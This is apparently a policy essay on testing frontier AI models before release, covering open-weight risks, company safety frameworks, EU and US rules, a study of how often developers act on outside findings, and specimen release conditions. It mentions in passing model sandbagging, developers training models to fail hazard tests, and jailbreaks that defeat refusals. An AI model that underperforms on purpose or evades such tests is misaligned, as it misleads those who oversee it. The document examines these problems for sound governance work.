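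People also disagree about which existing tools belong in the baseline. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models and with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, as a stand-in for what someone might get by defeating a closed model's safeguards. If those safeguards work well, including that version in the baseline makes a new open model look less dangerous than it is.

An open release changes the baseline for judging the risks of other models. Riegler and colleagues explain that Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks assigns a score of zero when a public tool could produce an equivalent result without extra expertise. After the release of K3.1 Pro, some jailbreaks that get hacking help from a closed model might score zero, though they would have counted as serious in September. That score would accurately reflect the marginal risk, but one company's decision to publish its weights would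 have made it easier for others to justify weaker safeguards.

A low price can also increase risk in a way that test scores don't show. According to AISI, on tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 at advertised prices. Someone with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the open model, even though the two had similar scores.

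### The case for publishing and the case for conditions

Open weights have large benefits. A hospital or law firm can run a model on its own machines without sending confidential data to an AI company. Users can adapt the model to their work, and no supplier can change or withdraw the copy they rely on. Publication also spreads control over AI among more companies and helps small ones compete.

Publishing weights also helps safety research. It gives every evaluator the deep access to a model's internals that closed developers rarely grant, and the developer can't withdraw that access if it dislikes the findings. Ryd and colleagues, for instance, could study ways to remove sandbagging in gpt-oss-120b because OpenAI had published its weights. Findings made after publication come too late to affect that release, but they can affect the next one.

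Restrictions in one country may also just send users to models from other countries. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that American businesses were adopting Chinese open models because of their low cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. It found no American open model that could compete on price and performance, and recommended building one. It also warned that the Chinese models' behaviour and security could differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A condition that made it impractical for American companies to publish model weights would leave those businesses with the same Chinese models, and a classified threshold would be especially hard for a small open developer to plan for.

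The main argument for conditions is that publication is irreversible. If an open model turns out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested, defenders have to cope with it indefinitely. Delaying publication does much less harm, because a company can offer the model through its servers while outsiders test it, though users who need to run it privately would have to wait.

The argument that someone else will soon publish an equally capable model is somewhat persuasive when the lag is only a few months, though even that delay gives time to repair software. The argument doesn't apply to a developer that would be the first to publish a model with a new level of ability. It is also weaker for biology, because AISI's estimates of a short lag concern hacking and general ability, and defences against a pathogen take longer to prepare than a software update.

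Moonshot already offered a short period of hosted access before releasing weights. It scheduled the release of the weights for 11 days after it introduced K3 and 12 days after K3.1 Pro. The European code's 20 business days would have extended the wait to about four weeks. Even that helps only if evaluators can fine-tune the model during the wait, because ordinary hosted access would let them test the model as released but not what someone else could turn it into.

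## What existing rules require, and whether outside findings change anything

Three leading developers have written their own rules for releasing dangerous models: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind works under and which reached version 3.1 in April. Public authorities have added the European Union's Code of Practice, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

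| Rules | What triggers them | Strong elicitation | Outside testing | Weights | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Regular risk reports, and dangerous abilities it names | Anthropic tests versions without safeguards | A company trust can request a review of a risk report | A published list of protections, with sophisticated state attackers excluded | Anthropic |
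| OpenAI's framework | "High" or "Critical" ability | Required | If OpenAI thinks it is warranted and testers are available | Stronger security from "High" upwards | OpenAI |
| Google's framework | Critical capability levels | Tests should use suitable scaffolds | Optional | Targets broadly matched to RAND's SL2 to SL4 | Google |
| EU Code | Models that pose systemic risk | Required, to the state of the art | Required, with two exceptions | A security goal that covers outsiders and insiders | The company, or the European Commission under the AI Act |
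| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ training operations | No method set | Optional, but the company must disclose it | The company must describe its protections | The company |
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified level of hacking ability | Classified | By the government, if the company agrees | No demands on the company | The company |

### The companies' own frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of 12 companies and finds that they have much the same structure. A company names a dangerous ability, tests for it, and promises tighter weight security and stronger safeguards if a model has it. OpenAI, for example, treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology and chemistry. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), OpenAI therefore released the model with refusal training, filters that scanned conversations in real time,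 and action against the accounts of people who broke the rules.

Of the three frameworks, OpenAI's has the most demanding instructions on elicitation, but it leaves outside testing to OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI's leaders decide whether to release a model after an internal safety group advises them. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Marginal risk is already part of a leading company's rules. Now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, OpenAI could try to use that clause to relax its requirements on hacking capabilities.

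OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets risk tiers for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. The EU Code requires every signatory to assess these same four risks. The document also has a section on "critical safety incidents", the term used in California's law. OpenAI seems to have written it largely with regulators in mind, so public rules are already influencing companies' written policies.

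Google ties its security targets to RAND's levels, which makes them easier to compare with other companies' claims. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that Google's framework did not specify the measures for reaching each level, because Google expected them to "evolve substantially". That is a fair reason, since attackers' methods change too. But without a list of measures to check, an outsider would have to judge whether Google's protections could stop the attackers in question.

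Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped an earlier promise to halt development if it could not put the required safeguards in place first. It now relies more on publishing risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Even so, in a November 2026 essay announcing a delay in training its next model, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would not make new frontier models generally available until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

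No American statute required Anthropic to do either of these things, and the second applies to internal use, which most rules barely address. But Anthropic set the requirement itself and can end the hold when it considers the filters good enough. A company in a weaker commercial position might go ahead with the same filters.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their frameworks and other safety practices. Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led five of the six categories. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a variety of outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with Mistral in last place. Rankings like these show which companies are more careful than others, but not whether even the most careful one is ready to release a particular model.

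### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The Act sets broad duties for developers of such models, and the Code of Practice explains how they can meet them. Signing the code is optional, but a company that declines, as Meta did, has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

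The Code covers elicitation in by far the most detail of the public rules in the table. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art and minimise the risk of both under-elicitation and sandbagging. These methods must also match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. The Code suggests fine-tuning, better scaffolds and more computing power during the test, so a quick run with a plain prompt would not be enough.

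Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, on the access and time terms described earlier. The first exception is for a model that is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed. This is sensible for minor updates, but it relies on the company to judge correctly which updates are minor. A company could get this badly wrong, as the jump in hacking ability from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro shows.

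The second exception applies when a company has searched early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. So few organisations can do this work that a company might search in good faith and still need the exception, particularly if several developers are preparing releases in the same month.

Under the Code, each signatory should set a security goal for model weights that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include non-state outside attackers and insiders. Anthropic's published account of its security excludes insiders with access to the relevant systems, so whether the company meets the Code may depend on how strictly the Commission reads that requirement.

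A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. But the exemption will cover more closed models as open ones improve. If someone compares only general ability, it could also wrongly exempt a model that is weaker overall but better at biology.

The Code tells a signatory to go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, based on its own risk tiers and a safety margin. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these models. It can demand information, have independent experts evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before a release, so the Commission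 will mostly use these powers after a release. A recall order could shut down a hosted model but could not retrieve published weights.

METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for companies, based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. METR warned that it did not consider the sample state of the art or believe it would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A company could apparently do much of what these rules require and still, in METR's view, take too much risk.

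### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines, roughly, as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes at least $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

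A company can truthfully answer that none did. It also chooses its own test methods, so a company that tested a model with a weak scaffold and a small token budget would probably comply if it described the test honestly. It has to explain how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and alteration, but it doesn't have to reach any particular level of security.

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, and breaking the company's own framework counts as a violation. This gives companies' promises some legal force. If a company promises in its framework not to sell a model above a certain threshold without stronger safeguards, and sells it without them anyway, the state's attorney general can take the company to court. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, and it can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

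*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach. AI changes so quickly that lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the reasoning, and government bodies check what they claim. The report admits that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluation and make sure that it hears enough about serious incidents. Until it does, there will be more trusting than verifying. (Two people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.)

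The report adds that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law, due to take effect in January 2027, instead follows California's disclosure model. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California.

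### Executive Order 14409

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process to measure how good models are at hacking and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

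The other was a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies and give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the government should see the model well before the public does. An earlier draft, which Trump abandoned in May, allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order's 30-day maximum is about as long as the EU Code's 20 business days, which is a minimum for most tests.

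The order doesn't set requirements for how companies protect their weights, but it does require safeguards for the models and information that companies give the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would attract attackers. It also cites a presidential memorandum, signed three days after the order, that tells security agencies to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI.

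The same analysis lists ways the voluntary review could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the classified criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The criteria cover only hacking, so a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not count.

#### The clause against licensing

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits what officials can do under that section, but not their powers under other laws. In the same month, the administration made Anthropic suspend access to its new models. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such direct action fits with the order's voluntary approach and how it affects companies' willingness to cooperate.

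The order by itself appears to let a developer release any model it likes, but a developer that remembers the events of June might think it wise to get the government's agreement first. The voluntary review could therefore affect releases a good deal, though the pressure comes from what officials might do and not from any published rule.

#### A framework that few have seen

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, according to a White House official, the framework was complete by its August deadline and talks on the next steps were under way. Officials then showed it to selected technology companies. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*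 (Stan, 2026) said that officials had left most smaller and open-source developers out of the preview.

The coalition makes a good case that secrecy strengthens the largest companies while everyone else has to guess. There are sound reasons to keep the test questions secret, but those reasons don't apply to the timetable, what a company has to hand over, or how it can challenge a result.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it. In October, it proposed that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as separate assessors. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers because their contracts restrict outside work. Under the proposal, government officials would still make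 the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for who can become a trusted partner, because the order contains none.

An extra assessor would take some time and money but would catch some technical errors that the NSA might miss. It would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which already sponsors several of these centres. The proposal would also leave the threshold secret, so the public would learn that someone had checked a result but not what the model could do.

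### A voluntary accord and several bills

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan that centres on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as a continuation of self-regulation. In December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the plan's first deadlines. Each company, including xAI's owner SpaceX, is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. It should have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

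Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its promise to hire an auditor by signing a contract on New Year's Eve, and then release several models before the auditor reported on any of them.

Some members of Congress want more than this. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws, according to a Reuters report described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By December there were three more bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would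 override stronger state laws.

An unsigned proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), takes a similar position. It is a policy outline, not a bill.

| Proposal | Who would test | Control over releases |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal or outside use | The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
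| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A company would need approval before each release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| The unsigned framework | Federal examiners inside companies | It describes no power to stop a civilian release |

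Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR's licences would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the main change for companies would be that the rules were public. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and it is the only one with a Republican backer. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. At the pace of recent releases, several generations of models could come out before the tests began.

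The unsigned framework starts with a common scale of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and decide which safeguards each one requires. They would model the scale on the Department of Energy's classification of nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control's biosafety levels for laboratories. Officials would have six months to publish the scale.

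Federal examiners based inside the leading companies would then check whether each model's safeguards match its level. They would have full access to models and facilities and would check protection against both theft and misuse. The same team would therefore see both the capability test results and the state of weight security, which few other instruments combine. Military AI would need independent testing before use, and companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties.

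The comparison with nuclear facilities has limits. An inspector can work out the hazard at a nuclear site from the kind and amount of material there, but a model's hazard depends on how its capabilities are elicited and can rise after launch. The framework doesn't address elicitation or how often examiners would have to reclassify a model. If they relied on one test before launch, a model could stay classified as low hazard after its hazard had risen.

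Britain has fewer formal powers than any of these proposals would create. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's rules, including the lack of legal powers to access a model, independently verify a company's safety claims, and stop a release. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for releases that can't be reversed. The UK AI Security Institute has produced much of the best public evidence on dangerous capabilities, but companies can lawfully ignore its findings.

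### How often companies act on outside findings

The most systematic attempt to find out whether companies do ignore such findings is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports dated March 2023 to August 2026 from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, then narrowed the findings in stages.

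| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Of those, findings that met criteria for significant risk, fixed in advance | 179 |
| Of those, findings without a specific and proportionate response that the company had documented publicly | 154 (86%) |

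Casper and colleagues used the developers' own public safety frameworks to decide what might be a hazard. This makes their findings harder for the companies to dismiss, because the companies say they take these dangers seriously.

A response counted only if the company took a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the step publicly and explicitly attribute it to the outside finding. Of the 179 significant findings, only 25 (14%) had a response that met this standard and was proportionate to the risk.

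The definition leaves out problems a company fixed quietly. Suppose an outside team reports a jailbreak, and within a week the company retrains its filter and announces "improved biology safeguards" without mentioning the team. In the study, that would count as no documented response. A company may have good reasons to keep quiet, since describing a repair can help people find similar weaknesses, and many evaluators work under confidential contracts. It may also have found the same problem itself and see no reason to credit the team.

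Evaluators also often report problems privately before a release. If the company fixes a problem in time and nobody publishes the original finding, the case never enters the study. The study could therefore leave out some of the cases in which outside testing worked best.

The share of warnings that companies ignored could therefore be much lower than 86%. If companies quietly dealt with at least 65 of the 154 (42%), then fewer than half of the 179 significant findings went unanswered. That is possible, but nobody outside the companies can check, and a regulator deciding whether to allow a release can't count repairs it doesn't know about.

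The figure might also overstate the companies' success, because the study measured only whether they responded, and a documented step may not have removed the danger.

Casper and colleagues also looked for effects on public policy. They documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. The number of binding actions may rise, because some of the findings were only months old by November and laws take longer than that. Even so, one is very few for reports that go back to early 2023.

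The study doesn't show how often an outside finding delayed or prevented a release. Individual cases suggest this is rare. Moonshot went ahead with releasing Kimi K3's weights after the British and American assessment, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo Research. Both decisions may have been right, but no rule required either company to explain its choice.

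Casper and colleagues compared this with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI needs formal arrangements for giving evaluators access, responding to their findings, fixing problems, verifying the fixes and following up. If companies had to reply publicly to each significant finding, even with sensitive details removed, outsiders could at least tell whether a company had quietly fixed the problem or left it unfixed.

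## How a release condition could be written

Companies can leave outside findings unanswered partly because few rules specify what must happen after a bad result. A binding release condition sets those consequences before anyone runs the test. It has to be precise, because a company that wants to launch soon will tend to interpret vague wording in its own favour.

### The parts of a condition

A condition should first identify the model and the form of release it covers. A fingerprint is more exact than a name, which a company may use for several versions. The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the weights file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The condition should also list the settings because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the same weights can become riskier when a company adds a tool, loosens a filter or changes which model answers which requests.

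The condition would next state the claim to be tested, the threat actor it concerns, and how much effort the evaluator must make on that actor's behalf. A test could disprove a claim about what ten skilled people with $1 million could do with the model, but not the claim that "the model is safe".

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If the company must show that the model is below a threshold, an inconclusive test delays the release. If the evaluator must show that the model is above it, the company can release the model after an inconclusive test, and so benefits from giving the evaluator too little access. As a further protection, Brundage and colleagues borrow a rule from financial auditing that the auditor should hold a refusal of access against the company unless there is a good reason for it.

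Third-party testing requires someone to choose the evaluator, someone to pay it, and someone to decide what the result means. The Federation of American Scientists would leave that last decision to federal agencies, as in FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. Payment is harder to arrange. Auditing rules in other fields typically treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator with six equally large AI clients would get about 17% of its fees from each, which is above both thresholds. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the money could instead come from insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy, but they recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

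A test result also needs an expiry date and a list of changes that would invalidate it sooner. The AI Security Institute's examples of such changes include connecting a model to web search, training it for a particular subject, letting customers fine-tune it, and someone else releasing a better scaffold. Evaluators could not keep up if every small update required a full test, so a condition could instead require a quick automated test after each listed change, and a full one if the quick test gives a worrying result. The institute has piloted similar tiers, allowing one to two weeks for the lightest, including the report, and several weeks for the most thorough. Because a quick test may miss something, a full one should still take place on a fixed date.

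If the model fails, the company might have to delay release, choose a narrower form of release or, if the model is already on sale, withdraw it by a set date. The company should be allowed to improve the model and try again, but not to keep retesting the same version until it passes by chance. A dangerous model with a 5% chance of passing each time has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. The evaluator should therefore combine all the results for the same version.

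Exceptions are sometimes reasonable, for instance when software maintainers urgently need a model's help to repair a flaw, but the company shouldn't grant its own. An outside body could grant an exception limited to named users and a few weeks, and publish the reason. That body should also publish the outcome of every test, including failed and abandoned ones. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, and the auditor would confirm that the summary was fair.

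### An illustration: elicited capability

Both examples use invented names and numbers. The first sets out what a company must show before it can treat a model as below a threshold for hacking capability.

A release condition could read: "This condition covers model M-7, with the attached fingerprint and settings, when the company offers it to customers through its own servers. The regulator chooses the evaluator and pays it from a levy on developers. The evaluator must have a helpful-only version of the model, permission to fine-tune it and at least 20 business days to test it. The evaluator must find that ten skilled people with $1 million of computing could not get the model to solve 60% of at least 200 unpublished hacking tasks. For that finding, the top of the 95% confidence interval for the best score, plus 10 percentage points for later improvements, must be below 60%. The finding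 lasts six months, or until the company makes a change on the attached list. Without a current finding, the company must end public access within ten days. Only the regulator may grant an exception, for named users and at most 30 days. The regulator publishes its reasons and the result of every test."

Each phrase blocks a way of meeting the condition without giving the protection.

| Wording | Looser wording | What could get through |
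|---|---|---|
| "with the attached fingerprint and settings" | "the M-7 family" | The evaluator tests an early version, and the company sells a stronger one |
| "through its own servers" | "for release" | The company uses a result for a hosted product to justify publishing the weights |
| "The regulator chooses the evaluator" | "an independent evaluator" | The company approaches several firms and hires the least demanding |
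| "ten skilled people with $1 million" | "a typical user" | The model is harmless in a novice's hands but very useful to a criminal gang |
| "unpublished" | "recognised" | The developer trains the model to fail those particular tasks |
| "a helpful-only version, permission to fine-tune it" | "appropriate access" | The evaluator counts refusals as inability |
| "must be below 60%" | "no evidence that it exceeds 60%" | A model passes because the test was too short or too small |
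| "or until the company makes a change" | "at the time of release" | The company adds a much better scaffold a month later |
| "must end public access within ten days" | "will consider further measures" | The model fails, and nothing happens |
| "Only the regulator may grant an exception" | "except where justified" | The company decides that a rival's launch is justification enough |

Clause 5 is strict, but a larger set of tasks makes it easier for a safe model to pass. With 200 tasks, a model can solve about 85 (42%) and still pass. In the earlier example with 50 tasks, the limit was about 17 (34%), because chance affects the score more when there are fewer tasks. A developer that finds the margin unfair therefore has a reason to support writing more tasks.

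### An illustration: access to weights

> 1. This condition covers every full copy of M-7's weights, including backups, altered versions and partners' copies, from the day training produces the first one.
> 2. An assessor chosen and paid as in the first specimen must confirm that no more than 50 accounts could read any copy throughout the past three months. Software accounts count, and so do administrators who could give themselves access.
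> 3. A second employee must have approved every grant of access before it took effect. The assessor compares all grants with all approvals.
> 4. Testers with the skill and budget of a criminal gang must have spent eight weeks trying and failing to reach a harmless marker file stored in the same way as the weights.
> 5. The assessor's finding lasts six months. It lapses at once if anyone gains unauthorised access to a machine that holds a copy, and the company must report this within 24 hours.
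> 6. If the finding lapses, the company must stop widening access to the model until the assessor has checked the repair. The first specimen's rules on exceptions and publication apply.

| Wording | Looser wording | What could get through |
|---|---|---|
| "every full copy" | "the production weights" | Hundreds of people can read a forgotten backup |
| "from the day training produces the first one" | "at launch" | A thief copies the weights months before the launch |
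| "Software accounts count" | "50 employees" | Contractors and AI agents have access without counting towards the limit |
| "could read" | "have permission under company policy to read" | The policy names 50 accounts, but the system admits 400 |
| "throughout the past three months" | "on the day of the inspection" | The company removes accounts the night before and restores them afterwards |
| "before it took effect" | "with regular review" | Someone copies the weights before anyone reviews the access |
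| "and failed" | "the company commissions attack exercises" | The testers reach the file, and the company has still kept its promise |
| "It lapses at once" | "the company reports material incidents" | The company calls a break-in immaterial and carries on |

This example covers only part of weight security. To verify that a company had reached SL3, RAND's level for stopping criminal groups and disgruntled insiders, an assessor would also have to check the limits on outgoing data, the insider-threat programme and many other measures.

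### Combining the two findings

A regulator could use a table like this one to decide the widest release that the two findings allow together.

| Capability finding | Below SL3, or unverified | Verified SL3 | Verified SL4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Published weights | Published weights | Published weights |
| Cannot be ruled out | Internal use by a named team | Selected partners | Public hosted access |
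| Above the threshold | No use until the company has isolated the weights | Internal use by a named team | Selected partners |

The first row applies only if the evaluator also tested what hostile further training could do and used the larger margin required for publication. Otherwise, public hosted access is the most that is allowed. Hosted access in the second row assumes that the safeguards have passed a separate test. Each kind of harm should have its own table, and the strictest result across the tables should apply.

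The cells are policy choices, and no test can show that they are right. Security assessments have placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, so these cells would prevent either company from releasing a model above the threshold. That is arguably too strict for hacking, since anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro and withholding a similar closed model would mostly keep it from defenders. The strict cells might still be justified for biology, where defences take longer to prepare.

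Refusing a release also does little to protect the weights, because they're on the company's machines whether or not customers can use the model. With a narrow release, fewer machines and partners hold copies, but the left-hand column works mainly by giving the company a commercial reason to improve its security.

### A gate before each release, or a review of the whole company

The first example is a condition that a company must meet before it offers a model to the public. Dario Amodei has called for such a condition, with mandatory outside tests and a government agency able to block or withdraw a model. He compared it to the inspection of aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The alternative is a periodic review, in which auditors examine all of a company's models, its security and how it makes decisions, perhaps once or twice a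 year.

A release condition applies when it is easiest to hold a model back, and once the weights are published, the company can no longer do so. But the condition covers only what the company proposes to release. If "release" means a public launch, staff can use a dangerous model internally for months without triggering the condition. Applying it before internal use would help, although evaluators would still depend on the company to tell them that the model existed.

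A periodic review with enough access can find undisclosed models, for instance by comparing records of computing use with the company's list of models. But the review may happen only after a model is released. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 by September, so an annual review could have come too late for all three.

Aviation shows that requiring approval in advance can work, and also how it can fail. Brundage and colleagues call aviation's safety record exceptional compared with other transport, and credit advance approval of new designs as one of several reasons. But the US regulator had delegated so much of the checking that Boeing certified 96% of the parts for its own 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

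Some Boeing employees represented the regulator inside the company. In internal surveys, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. The surveys are a good argument against putting inspectors on the developer's payroll, though they don't prove that this pressure caused the crashes. The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, employs the inspectors it stations permanently at power plants.

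Whole-company reviews can fail for similar reasons. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in scandal, it paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was partly checking work it had helped to design, and it could have lost both contracts by giving an unfavourable audit.

European rules for high-risk products combine an outside check before sale with later spot checks and recalls. AI companies could face a similar combination. A periodic review would verify weight security and cover internal models, and each new model or large update would have to pass tests before release. The pre-release check would take less time because it could rely on a recent security finding.

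Evaluators embedded in the company could watch for changes between reviews. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's November principles for legislation list embedded evaluators separately from testing and auditing. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter also calls embedded evaluation a complement to other oversight, not a replacement.

### Objections to binding conditions

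Testing delays releases. For a company that releases a model every three months, four weeks of testing takes up nearly a third of the time between releases. During the delay, defenders go without a better tool for finding flaws, and customers may turn to a foreign rival. Evaluators can shorten the wait by preparing on an earlier version, and selected partners may be able to use the model in the meantime. The company should be allowed to make an urgent repair to a safeguard immediately and have it tested afterwards, because waiting would leave the public less protected.

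The shortage of assessors is harder to solve. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of leading models. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff and METR between 21 and 50. The Frontier Model Forum says a lack of technical standards makes evaluators' results hard to compare.

Demand for testing can create a supply of testers. Regulation and the need for customers' trust helped to build a large industry of product-testing laboratories, and one safety mark, UL, now appears on 22 billion products a year. But that industry took far longer to build than AI companies take to produce a new model, and a sudden requirement for hundreds of audits would encourage careless ones. Starting with the few companies at the frontier would be better. If no qualified evaluator is available, the condition should limit the company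 to a narrower release rather than exempt it.

Two California laws signed in September 2026 set out a framework for independent verification organisations and create a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The registry isn't due until January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the laws because national and international standards are still developing and separate Californian rules could add to the confusion.

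Registration alone wouldn't stop a company from shopping for a lenient evaluator. Having the regulator choose the evaluator should prevent most of this, although a regulator can also choose badly or for political reasons. A second team could repeat a sample of tests, particularly those with scores just below a threshold, and the regulator could stop using evaluators whose results often can't be reproduced.

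Developers might also train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests. Keeping the tasks unpublished makes this harder, as does banning developers from storing the evaluator's requests or training on them. Evaluators can also hide distinctive text in their test files and later check whether a model has learned it. They still need a steady supply of new tasks, because a company learns something from every result.

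Large companies could afford all this more easily. If a thorough audit costs $1 million, it would take 0.2% of annual revenue at a company earning $500 million and 20% at one earning $5 million. Revenue thresholds like the one in SB 53 are meant to spare small developers, but according to Lawfare, startups dispute that they prevent higher compliance costs. A revenue threshold could also exempt a small company that has trained a published model to be much more dangerous. A fairer rule would put every capable model through a cheap automated test, require the full assessment only if the result was worrying, and pay for small companies' assessments from the levy.

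Finally, people may take a pass as proof that the model is safe. Financial auditors have long had this problem, because much of the public believes that an audit guarantees there was no fraud, when it offers only reasonable assurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Every published finding should therefore name the model version, the threat actor, the budget and the expiry date, and the condition could forbid the company from advertising its model as "certified safe". Passing also shouldn't give the company broad protection from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues think that giving companies such protection in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.
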